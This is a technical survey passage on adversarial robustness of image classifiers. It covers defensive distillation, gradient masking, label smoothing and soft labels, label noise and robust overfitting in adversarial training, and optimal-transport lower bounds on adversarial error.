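3. Set the second network's temperature back to 1 before using it.

On one network, defensive distillation reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that it also protected against the fast gradient sign method.

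The protection came mostly from the change of temperature. In a two-class problem, a network needs a logit gap of 20 × ln 99, or about 92, to give a class 99% at T = 20. At T = 1, the same gap gives the other class a probability of about 10^−40. A computer using ordinary precision rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1, so the prediction minus the target is zero and there is no gradient for an attack to follow. Papernot and colleagues found that distillation reduced these gradients by a factor of 10^30 and attributed the robustness to this reduction.

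But lowering the temperature multiplies every logit by the same number, so it doesn't move the boundary. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by shrinking the logits before the softmax and making two other small changes. On MNIST, the modified attack made the distilled network choose the attacker's target class for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. They concluded that distilled networks were no more resistant to such attacks than unprotected ones. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), two of defensive distillation's inventors accepted that attackers could evade it.

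This failure is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways this can happen. A defence may contain operations with missing or incorrect gradients, behave randomly, or use a computation so deep that the gradients vanish or explode. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from a leading machine learning conference that year relied on such effects.

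### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is a simpler way to soften labels. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced it to stop image classifiers from becoming too confident. It takes a share α of the probability from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the labelled class gets 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap between the labelled class's logit and the others. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 91% and 1%, and the best gap is ln 91, or about 4.5.

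*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argued that smoothing also makes networks more robust, at least against gradient-based attacks, because it reduces the difference between the gradients of the class logits, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change the logits' order. But smoothing also reduces the gap between the logits themselves. An input's distance from the decision boundary is roughly this gap divided by its slope, the rate at which the gap changes as the input moves toward the boundary. An input with a gap of 5 and a slope of 100 is about 0.05 from the boundary, and so is one with a gap of 0.5 and a slope of 10. Smoothing therefore makes a network more robust only if it reduces the slope by a larger factor than the gap.

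Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the claim with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. They chose α = 0.9, which gave the highest accuracy under PGD. This smoothing is extreme, since the target is only 19% for the labelled class and 9% for each of the others. Below about α = 0.3, smoothing gave little protection even against PGD. The table compares the smoothed network with one trained by standard adversarial training, using a budget of 8/255 for the direct attacks.

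| Attack | Accuracy, label smoothing | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| Single step | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD aimed at different wrong classes, 18 restarts | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| PGD with automatic step size | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD from varied starting points, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.1% |
| PGD images computed on an ordinary network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

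Label smoothing made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find but did not remove them. Under the usual attacks, the smoothed network appeared more robust than the adversarially trained one, and it was also more accurate on ordinary images. Without smoothing, the same network had 0% accuracy under PGD. The best attack reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to almost zero, while the adversarially trained network lost only a few more points.

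Fu and colleagues offered a partial explanation. Smoothing at α = 0.9 reduces the best logit gap to about 0.75, which confines the logits to a narrow range. Following the direction in which the correct class's logit falls most steeply may then lead to a local dead end inside the permitted region instead of to the nearest boundary. Starting from a different point or taking larger steps often avoids the dead end. They acknowledged that they had not found out why label smoothing has this effect on the network.

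Two of the results should have raised suspicion of gradient masking even without the stronger attacks. Going from 10 large PGD steps to 20 smaller ones raised the network's accuracy by 11 points, although a finer search should normally find more adversarial examples. Images computed on a different network also fooled it far more often than images computed on the network itself, although an attacker with access to the network's own gradients has more information. Such tests can expose gradient masking but cannot rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat a list of five such warning signs as a conclusive test, although some defences that mask gradients do not show them.

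The same problem can affect networks trained on attacked images. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combined single-step adversarial training with label smoothing, and the resulting network's apparent robustness came largely from gradient masking. Soft labels in adversarial training can also have a different purpose, as in *LTD* (2021), which distils them from another network.

### Uniform smoothing and real ambiguity

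Label smoothing gives every image of a class the same target. With α = 0.1, a clear photograph of a cat and the blurred picture both get a target of 91% cat, and "dog" gets the same 1% as "ship". The soft label from human answers would be close to 100% cat for the photograph, and 60% cat and 40% dog for the blurred picture.

After smoothing, six of the ten near-identical pictures have a target of 91% cat and 1% dog, and the other four have the reverse. A network that fits these targets still has to switch from a logit gap of 4.5 to one of −4.5 somewhere between the pictures. Smoothing keeps the slope from growing without limit, but the boundary still bends around the conflicting labels. Human soft labels give all ten pictures nearly the same target, so the boundary doesn't need to bend. If conflicting hard labels are an important cause of adversarial vulnerability, human soft labels should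 protect a network better than uniform smoothing does.

In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people to give probabilities for the one or two most likely classes of an image and to rule out impossible ones. Their answers provided soft labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of them chosen because the CIFAR-10H workers had disagreed about them. Collins and colleagues then trained three network designs on about 7,000 images and varied the labels of only 900. The table shows the loss on 3,000 other images after a single-step attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

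| Labels for the 900 images | Loss after attack |
|---|---|
| Hard labels | 15.5 ± 7.5 |
| Random labels | 13.5 ± 1.4 |
| Uniform labels | 10.2 ± 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10H, about 51 people per image | 8.8 ± 1.8 |
| Collins and colleagues, about 6 people per image | 8.9 ± 1.6 |

Human labels gave the lowest loss, but uniform labels, which carry no information about the image, achieved most of the same reduction. In a further comparison, ordinary label smoothing with α = 0.05 gave a loss of 7.0, while the two sets of human labels, now sampled one person at a time during training, gave 8.6 and 8.4. On a smaller test set of 100 mostly ambiguous images, the human labels had lower losses, 8.3 and 8.4, than smoothing, at 9.4. On both test sets, the uncertainty was large enough to account for the differences between smoothing and human labels.

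The number of annotators had a clearer effect. The loss after the attack was 19.2 when the network was trained on CIFAR-10H answers from one person per image, which amount to fixed hard labels. It was 14.2 with answers from two people and 8.6 with answers from all of them. This fits the idea that a single person's answer is a particularly harmful label for an ambiguous image. But Collins and colleagues measured only the loss, which falls when a network becomes less confident, and they left out PGD because its results were unstable.

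Tyrväinen (2021), in *Soft labels and supervised image classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Participants in her survey rated how strongly each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images showed the characteristics of every class. A residual network trained on these ratings resisted targeted attacks better than networks trained on hard labels, with or without uniform smoothing. This result favours labels with information about each image, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the network chooses one particular wrong class, so a network can resist it and still be easy to push into another.

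Even meaningless labels can improve accuracy under attack. *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification* (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to output a spectrogram of the spoken class name instead of a class probability. These networks were consistently more accurate under single-step and iterative attacks than networks trained with ordinary labels. Scrambled spectrograms and random matrices worked about as well, although they contain no information about which images are ambiguous or which classes look alike. Some of the benefit of any unusual label may therefore come from changing the output and the loss, and some may be gradient masking.

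Labels based on human judgments are not always better than artificial ones. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) studied blends of two images, which mixup normally labels in the same proportions as the blend. Replacing those labels with people's average estimate of the proportions made the networks perform worse on a set of measures that included robustness to a single-step attack. Performance improved substantially only when the labels also reflected how uncertain people were.

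A better test would compare networks trained on the human soft label of each image with networks trained on the average soft label of its class. Both kinds of label soften the targets and reflect that cats resemble dogs more than ships, but only image-level labels can differ between a blurred cat and a clear one. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on both kinds and found that those trained on image-level labels matched human answers better, but they attacked only the networks trained on image-level and hard labels. Attacking all three kinds of network with AutoAttack, and counting errors instead of measuring the loss, would show whether labels that reflect the ambiguity of each image make a network harder to fool.

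## Wrong and ambiguous labels in adversarial training

Adversarial training keeps each image's original label after altering the image. If that label was wrong, the network must fit it on a whole neighbourhood of images. Even a correct label can become too certain or wrong, because the alteration can make the image ambiguous. Adversarial training can therefore create label noise in a dataset that had none.

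### Labels that no longer match their images

In the two-Gaussian example from the introduction, a member of B at x = 1 has p(B|x) = 0.88. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 moves it to x = 0.5, where p(B|x) is 0.73, but adversarial training still labels it B with certainty. On average, the attack lowers the true probability of an example's label by about 13 percentage points. It also moves 15% of the examples across the true boundary, so the share of labels that contradict the Bayes classifier rises from 16% to 31%.

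Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, proved a general lower bound on this effect. Their Theorem 4.3 assumes that the attacker takes one step of length ε in the direction that lowers the label's true probability fastest. Let q be the average true probability of the labels before the attack, which they call the data quality. Let L bound the slope of p(y|x), and let s and S be its smallest and largest curvature within the budget, with s above zero. For m examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the noise rate after the attack satisfies

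η ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(s/L) − (ε²/4)S − √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

The first term grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the original images. The second corrects for curvature. The third allows for chance and is only 0.006 for 50,000 examples and δ = 5%.

If every original image is unambiguous, q is 1, the first term vanishes and the theorem guarantees nothing, so it is informative only for data whose classes already overlap. Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem for clear images by imagining identical images that certainly belong to class y. They suppose that an attack lowers the probability of y to 90%. Labels drawn from the new probabilities would differ from y 10% of the time, so Dong and colleagues count 10% of the labels as wrong. This example assumes that the attack changes the true probabilities, but whether that happens with real photographs is disputed.

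These wrong labels also differ from random flips because all the altered images in the example have the same label, and it is still the most probable one. A network that fits it therefore agrees with the Bayes classifier. The problem is closer to giving a blurred picture an overconfident hard label. It becomes as serious as flipped labels only when the attack moves images across the true boundary.

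### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, a model's accuracy on attacked new images falls as adversarial training continues, while its accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described it in 2020. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 47.4% and fell to 41.4% by the end of training. Ordinary accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.9% over the same period.

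Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the mismatched labels. If they are right, robust overfitting should weaken when the budget is smaller or the original images are clearer, because both reduce the noise rate in the theorem. Both predictions held on CIFAR-10. To test the second, they ranked the training images by the probability that a group of networks assigned to their labels and kept only the highest-ranked images. This removes rare images as well as ambiguous ones, so the result does not show that ambiguity was the cause.

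Dong and colleagues also tested the effect of the altered images without adversarial training. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using a network that was already robust, and then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. With an attack budget of 16/255, the new network overfitted markedly. It did not overfit on the original images, or on images with random noise of up to 80/255. They conclude that changing the images causes overfitting only if it changes their true class probabilities. But unlike random noise, an attack also adds patterns that a network associates with another class, and these could conflict with the label even if people see no change. Asking people to label the attacked images would help distinguish the two explanations.

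When a large network was trained for a very long time, its error under attack fell, rose, and then began to fall again after about 1,000 passes through the data. This pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, usually requires many wrong labels in ordinary training, so it is a further hint of label noise.

If mismatched labels cause the problem, better labels should reduce it. Dong and colleagues first trained one network adversarially, then used its predictions on attacked images as soft labels for a second network with the same design. They divided the first network's logits by a temperature T and mixed the resulting probabilities (weighted by λ) with the original hard label. They chose the T and λ that best predicted the labels of attacked validation images. The table shows peak and final accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

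| Dataset | Hard labels, peak | Hard labels, end | Corrected labels, peak | Corrected labels, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 41.4% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8% | 19.8% | 26.4% | 26.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.2% | 15.4% | 18.3% | 18.4% |

The corrected labels almost eliminated robust overfitting but raised the peak by less than two points, so stopping training at the right time already gives most of the benefit. A fixed setting of T = 2 and λ = 0.5 still left a drop of 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, so the amount of softening matters.

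*Soften to Defend* (2024) also replaces hard labels with labels refined by the model's own predictions. It links robust overfitting to the memorisation of noisy hard labels, citing as evidence that the size of the gradient keeps increasing while robust accuracy falls.

### Does adversarial training refuse to fit wrong labels?

A wrong label should be harder to fit in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because the network must give the wrong class to every image within ε of the mislabelled one. If an image with a different, correct label lies less than 2ε away, the ε-neighbourhoods of the two images overlap and no classifier can fit both labels under attack.

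Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary convolutional network fitted every label, but a network trained adversarially with ε = 0.3 misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

However, randomly relabelling 15% of MNIST affects about 9,000 images. One in ten keeps its correct label by chance, which leaves about 8,100 wrong labels. Even if all 994 misclassified images had wrong labels, the network still fitted about 7,100 of the wrong labels, or 88%. One likely reason is that two MNIST images usually differ by almost the full range from black to white in at least one pixel, so their neighbourhoods seldom overlap at ε = 0.3.

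Sanyal and colleagues also examined wrong labels already in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Neither ordinary adversarial training nor TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the predictions on the original and altered images, fitted any of the mislabelled examples the paper shows. But they picked these examples from the robust networks' training errors, so they could not have found wrong labels that the networks had fitted.

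Other experiments confirm that the resistance is limited. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which TRADES fitted attacked images whose labels were all random, whereas standard adversarial training collapsed to random guessing once the noise rate passed a threshold. According to a review of earlier studies in *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), wrong labels in adversarial training reduce ordinary accuracy more than robust accuracy.

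### Rare images with correct labels

The pressure that stops a network from fitting some wrong labels also stops it from fitting correctly labelled but unusual images, which can look just like labelling errors.

Sanyal and colleagues checked this with self-influence, the same measure as Paleka and Sanyal's memorisation scores. On CIFAR-10, images that an adversarially trained network misclassified but an ordinary network classified correctly had higher self-influence than other images of their class. Some also closely resembled an image in the test set, and the adversarially trained network misclassified both.

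This makes adversarially trained models less accurate on ordinary images. The table shows Sanyal and colleagues' results on unattacked images for a ResNet-50 trained with different L2 budgets.

| Training budget ε | Test images misclassified | Training images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 4.75% | 0.02% |
| 0.25 | 7.23% | 2.77% |
| 1 | 18.38% | 13.97% |

At ε = 0.25, the network fails to fit 2.8% of the training images, and its test accuracy falls by 2.5 points. If fewer than 1% of CIFAR-10's training labels are wrong, most of the images it fails to fit have correct labels. At ε = 1 it fails to fit 14%, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

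Sanyal and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off in a smaller experiment, using discs of different sizes in the plane, each containing a single class. Ordinary networks classified every disc correctly, but their decision boundaries passed very close to many of them. Adversarially trained networks misclassified the smallest discs but left wider margins around the large ones.

### What hard-to-learn examples do to robustness

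Leaving out images that a network can fit only by memorising them might improve robustness. Lee and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network and perturbations of up to 8/255. They measured each training image's difficulty by how often the network misclassified it during training. They measured robustness with adaptive auto attack, which adjusts its starting points automatically.

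Removing the 10,000 most difficult images, a fifth of the training set, raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71% and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

Lee and colleagues give a simple reason why an attack affects difficult images more. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, an example's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to 1/(1 + e^d), where d is its distance on the correct side of the boundary. An attack with budget ε replaces d with d − ε. With ε = 1, the pull of an easy example at d = 4 rises from 0.02 to 0.05, while that of a difficult one at d = 0.5 rises from 0.38 to 0.62, so the gap between them grows from 0.36 to 0.57.

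The timing of robust overfitting fits this account. When Lee and colleagues reduced the learning rate halfway through training, the network began to fit the difficult training images under attack just as its robust accuracy on new images began to fall. Its accuracy on the easiest training images barely changed.

They then trained networks on the 10,000 most difficult or the 10,000 easiest images alone.

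| Training | Easiest images: accuracy | Easiest images: under attack | Most difficult images: accuracy | Most difficult images: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.5% | – | 77.6% | – |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 75.7% | 62.0% | 45.5% | 22.5% |
| Adversarial, ε = 4/255 | 69.7% | 51.5% | 32.2% | 9.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 61.6% | 39.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

Networks given ordinary training learned almost as much from the difficult images as from the easy ones, but those given adversarial training at the full budget learned almost nothing from the difficult images. Their robust accuracy of 8.68% was below the 10% expected from guessing. The result from ordinary training is strong evidence that most of the difficult images are not simply mislabelled, since a network trained mainly on wrong labels could not have reached 77.6% accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

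In a further test, Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 most difficult images. This made about 9% of all the training labels wrong, yet robust accuracy at the end of training fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%. Ordinary accuracy fell more, from 86.82% to 82.31%. Removing the same images raised robust accuracy to 48.81%. Giving random labels to the 5,000 easiest images reduced robust accuracy throughout training. As with the human labelling errors in CIFAR-10, which images had wrong labels mattered more than how many did.

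Training on the most difficult images with their correct labels thus produced almost no more robustness than training on them with random labels. But Lee and colleagues did not sort these images into mislabelled, ambiguous and unusual ones, so the experiments do not show which kind is harmful. The most difficult images also come mostly from a few classes, which affects the results. When Lee and colleagues removed an equal number from each class in TRADES training, robust accuracy rose only from 54.08% to 54.22%, compared with 54.64% when they removed the most difficult images regardless of class.

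### A theory that assumes much of its conclusion

Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical model with two classes and three kinds of feature. A robust feature has mean ±μ, depending on the class, where μ is larger than the budget ε. Many non-robust features have means closer to zero than ε, so an attacker can reverse them. A memorisation feature looks robust in the training data but is non-robust in new data. Ordinary examples have the robust feature and a memorisation feature of zero, while hard-to-learn examples have the memorisation feature and no robust feature.

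Given m ordinary and n hard-to-learn examples, adversarial training gives no weight to the non-robust features and weights the other two in the ratio m to n. Lee and colleagues prove that adding hard-to-learn examples then lowers robust accuracy on new examples of both kinds. It lowers standard accuracy on ordinary examples but raises it on hard-to-learn ones.

Much of this follows from the assumptions. In the model, hard-to-learn examples by definition have nothing that survives an attack on new data, so a classifier trained on them cannot be robust on similar examples. The experiments on CIFAR-10 give this assumption some support. For example, a network trained without the 5,000 most difficult images classified none of them correctly under attack. But Lee and colleagues had chosen these images because networks kept misclassifying them, which made this result likely.

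The proof that ordinary examples are harmed also assumes that b, a constant the classifier adds to its score, is fixed and nonzero. Robust accuracy on these examples is the average of Φ(μ − ε + g) and Φ(μ − ε − g), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and g = b√(m² + n²)/m. With μ − ε = 1 and b = 0.5, raising n from 0 to m lowers robust accuracy from 81.2% to 78.6%. With b = 0, it is 84.1% for every n. Zero is the best value of b because the two classes are symmetrical, so the extra examples would not harm a classifier that learned b. A more natural model would give ordinary examples some random noise in the memorisation feature, and the extra weight on that feature would then do harm even with b = 0.

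### Smoothing labels in proportion to difficulty

Removing the right number of images is difficult. On CIFAR-10, the benefit peaked when Lee and colleagues removed about 20% of the images. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, removing the most difficult 10% slightly reduced robust accuracy. They therefore proposed difficulty-proportional label smoothing, which keeps every image but gives the difficult ones softer labels.

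The method trains with hard labels for 90 passes through the data and records how often the network misclassifies each image. It rescales these counts to a score r, from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the most difficult. The labelled class gets the probability 1 − (1 − λ)r, and the other classes share the rest equally. With λ = 0.5, the easiest image keeps its hard label, while the labelled class gets 90% for an image with r = 0.2 and 50% for the most difficult image.

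The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255. In most cases, uniform smoothing smooths labels by about the same average amount as the proportional method. Removal drops the hardest 10% of images.

| Dataset | Hard labels | Removal | Uniform smoothing | Proportional smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.8% | 52.6% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.4% | 28.1% | 27.7% | 29.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 35.2% | 40.9% | 38.4% | 42.0% |
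| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 33.1% | 33.2% | 32.1% | 34.8% |

Proportional smoothing did best on every dataset, while ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 87%. An ordinary PGD attack overstates these gains. On SVHN, accuracy under PGD rose from 52.9% to 76.5%, which Lee and colleagues recognised as a sign of gradient masking, a problem label smoothing also causes in ordinary training. The real gain, measured with the stronger attack, was about seven points.

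Whether the exact labels matter is less clear. With λ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the most difficult image gets 10% for each of the ten classes, so its label contains no information, yet robust accuracy was still 53.9%. Keeping hard labels but giving difficult images less weight in the loss achieved 53.2%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from reducing the influence of difficult images, though softer labels preserved more ordinary accuracy than lower weights did.

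The theory does not support proportional smoothing either. In Theorem 9, Lee and colleagues state that the best label probability is proportional to the strength of an example's robust feature. But they minimise a weighted sum of the label probabilities, each restricted to between 1/2 and 1, and such a sum is lowest when every probability is either 1/2 or 1. A label of 1/2 carries no information in a two-class problem, so minimising the sum amounts to giving some examples hard labels and discarding the rest.

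Other ways of softening labels give similar results. In a comparison over 200 passes through CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 52.8% and 52.9% for two methods that use the network's past predictions as labels, and 53.5% for distillation combined with averaging the network's weights over time. Proportional smoothing reached 54.0%, or 55.9% with weight averaging.

### Sharper labels for difficult classes

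*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to recommend the opposite. It gives sharper labels to difficult classes and softer labels to easy ones, to protect the classes that attackers can fool most easily.

They first trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with labels that assigned 80% probability to the correct class for every image. They then repeated the training, assigning 95% for difficult classes and 65% for easy ones. Under PGD, robust accuracy on the two most vulnerable classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. The average over all ten classes hardly changed, at 52.1% and 52.4%.

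The full method uses distillation, in which a large robust network supplies soft labels for a smaller one. After each pass through the data, the method lowers the temperature for classes where the smaller network's loss is above average, which sharpens their labels, and raises it for the others. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class was 31.0%, compared with 25.5% for RSLAD, the distillation method it builds on. Average robust accuracy was 50.3%, one point lower than RSLAD's.

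The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because one adjusts labels by class and the other by image. Sharpening the labels of all cat images gives them more influence over the boundary between cats and dogs, which protects cat images better but dog images somewhat less well. If only one unusual cat image gets a softer label, the model is under less pressure to memorise that image. Training could combine the two by giving cat images sharper labels on average but softening the labels of the most unusual ones.

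The goals also differ, as Zhao and colleagues want to improve the worst class without losing much average robustness, while Lee and colleagues want to raise the average. Even so, proportional smoothing helped difficult classes more than easy ones, raising average robust accuracy from 36.0% to 39.4% on the five most difficult CIFAR-10 classes and from 67.6% to 68.7% on the five easiest. The images that receive the most smoothing come mainly from the difficult classes, so this result suggests that sharper labels don't always help such classes.

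The baselines may partly explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues' first experiment compared two kinds of soft label, while Lee and colleagues compared soft labels with hard ones. Difficult classes may benefit from some smoothing but do worse when easy classes have sharper labels than they do. An experiment that varied the smoothing of individual images while keeping each class's average constant would separate the two effects.

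### Extra classes for attacked images

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with different forms of adversarial training and found that up to 40% of attacked images fooled all of them. They concluded that it is too strict to require an attacked image to keep its original class. But failure by four similar networks shows only that these images are difficult for such networks, not that their true class changed.

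Their method, DUCAT, gives each class a second, "dummy" class. Soft labels split the probability between the two, giving more to the real class for original images and more to the dummy for attacked images. When the network predicts "dummy cat", the system reports "cat". In their tests, adding DUCAT to standard adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy from 82.9% to 88.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 58.6%, a far larger gain than with any other soft-label method in this section.

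Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed that the gain in robustness was not real. AutoAttack is designed to push the score of "cat" below that of another class. The easiest way is to raise the score of "dummy cat", but the system converts this prediction back into "cat", so the attack fails. Yu and colleagues' attack lowers the scores of both "cat" and "dummy cat", giving more weight to whichever is higher, until a class other than these two scores highest. It reduced DUCAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 29.5%, well below the 46.7% that Wang and colleagues had measured for adversarial training without dummy classes.

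### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training can benefit from added wrong labels. Adversarial training uses the label twice, first to find a harmful change to the image and then to train the network on the changed image. They flipped labels in each step separately, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Wrong labels in the first step made the network less robust. An attack on a cat image mislabelled "dog" is designed to lower the network's confidence in "dog", so it tends to move the image further into the region the network classifies as "cat". The network then trains on something close to an ordinary picture of a cat. As the noise rate rose, ordinary accuracy increased and robust accuracy fell.

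Wrong labels in the second step reduced robust overfitting, and robust accuracy at the end of training improved as the noise rate rose to 30%. Starting with higher rates made training unstable. The team's method, NoiLIn, therefore flips a new random set of labels before each pass through the data and raises the noise rate when robust accuracy on validation images begins to fall. Combined with a stronger form of TRADES, it raised ordinary accuracy by 2.2 points and maintained accuracy under AutoAttack.

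This is consistent with the theorems about fitted label noise, because no flipped label stays in place long enough for the network to memorise it. Over many passes, an image whose label flips 20% of the time has an average target of 80% for its own class and 2.2% for each of the other nine. Redrawing the flips therefore acts like uniform label smoothing with some added randomness, just as redrawing labels from human answers acts like using human soft labels.

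Permanently flipping some labels can also help, at least in some models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Donhauser and colleagues in which flipping a fixed fraction of the training labels produced an estimator with lower adversarial error.

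## The lowest adversarial error possible when two classes overlap

Wrong labels and overconfident labels harm a classifier through its training, so a better training method could avoid the problem. Class overlap can set a minimum adversarial error that no training method can beat, even with more data, cleaner labels or a larger network. Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog look so alike that an attacker can turn either one into the same third image. A classifier has to give that image a single class, so it misclassifies the altered version of at least one of the two photographs.

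This limit applies under the observed-label standard, which compares the prediction with the original input's label.

Two inputs with different labels conflict if an attacker can move both to the same point. If the attacker can move each input by up to ε in some norm, this happens whenever the inputs are at most 2ε apart, because both can reach the midpoint. Classes can therefore conflict even if they do not overlap. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that an adversarial error of zero is possible only if the two classes lie at least 2ε apart.

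### Pairing off the two classes

Each conflict forces at least one error, but counting conflicts would overstate the total because one input may conflict with many others. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, solved this problem with optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

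A coupling pairs off the members of two classes so that it uses every member exactly once. For continuous distributions, it is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x on its own follows the distribution of one class and x′ that of the other. A pair costs 0 if its members conflict and 1 if they do not. The transport cost C is the lowest average cost that any coupling can achieve. Theorem 1 of Bhagoji and colleagues states that, for two equally common classes,

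lowest adversarial error = (1 − C)/2.

For example, suppose that four cats lie at 1, 2, 6 and 9 on a number line, four dogs lie at 5, 7, 10 and 12, and ε = 0.5. A cat and a dog conflict if they are at most 1 apart. The cat at 6 conflicts with the dogs at 5 and 7, and the cat at 9 conflicts with the dog at 10. Two of these three conflicts share a cat, so a coupling can include at most two of them. One lowest-cost coupling pairs 6 with 5 and 9 with 10, each at a cost of 0, and pairs the other two cats with the other two dogs, each at a cost of 1. The average cost is C = 2/4 = 0.5, and the lowest adversarial error is 25%, or two of the eight animals.

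The rule "cat below 3.5, dog above" achieves this. It classifies the cats at 1 and 2 and all four dogs correctly even after an attack, but misclassifies the cats at 6 and 9. Without an attacker, a rule with more boundaries could classify all eight correctly, so the Bayes error is zero.

### Why the formula is exact

One half of the proof establishes a lower bound on the error, using only the fact that a classifier under attack gets at least one member of each conflicting pair wrong. For any coupling, the error rates of the two classes therefore add up to at least the share of conflicting pairs, which is one minus the coupling's cost. The overall error is the average of the two rates, so it is at least half of that share. Every coupling gives a lower bound, and the coupling with the lowest cost gives the highest one.

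The other half shows that some classifier reaches this bound. For a finite number of points, this follows from the König–Egerváry theorem. The largest number of conflicting pairs with no point in common equals the smallest number of points needed to include at least one from every conflicting pair. A classifier needs to err only on those points, because no two of the remaining points conflict. It can answer "cat" everywhere within ε of a remaining cat and "dog" everywhere within ε of a remaining dog. In the example, each of the three conflicting pairs includes the cat at 6 or the cat at 9.

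Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof for general distributions. It uses Strassen's theorem, which says that C is the largest possible value of

(share of cats in S) − (share of dogs within 2ε of S)

over all closed sets S. With S containing the cats at 1 and 2, this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, as before. Such a set is a certificate that no cheaper coupling exists, because these cats have no dogs nearby to conflict with.

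Without an attacker, two inputs conflict only if they are identical. C is then the total variation distance between the classes, a standard measure of how little they overlap, and (1 − C)/2 is the Bayes error. As ε grows, more pairs conflict, so C falls or stays the same. It reaches zero when some coupling pairs every cat with a dog at most 2ε away, and no classifier can then do better than a coin flip under attack.

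In their later paper, Pydi and Jog extended the theorem to classes of unequal frequency, where part of the larger class stays unpaired. If 90% of the inputs are cats, the lowest adversarial error is at most 10%, because a classifier can answer "cat" for every input. Dohmatob's *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proved a similar lower bound for attacks that can't be described by a distance, such as erasing pixels, although classifiers cannot always achieve that bound.

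### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose two equally common classes, A and B, follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −2 for A and +2 for B. For any ε below 2, the lowest adversarial error is Q(2 − ε), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. This error is 2.3% with no attack, 6.7% at ε = 0.5 and 15.9% at ε = 1.

Suppose an attacker with ε = 0.5 moves every A right by 0.5 and every B left by 0.5, regardless of the classifier. The classes now have means of ±1.5 and a Bayes error of Q(1.5) = 6.7%, so no classifier can do better against this attack. A threshold at zero has at most this error against any attack with the same ε, because it misclassifies a B only if the original input was below 0.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations below B's mean. The threshold therefore achieves the lower bound, so both it and the attack are optimal.

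The coupling that Pydi and Jog constructed for this problem pairs as many As as possible with Bs exactly 1 unit (2ε) to their right. It can pair 13.4% of each class, so C is 86.6% and the error is again 6.7%.

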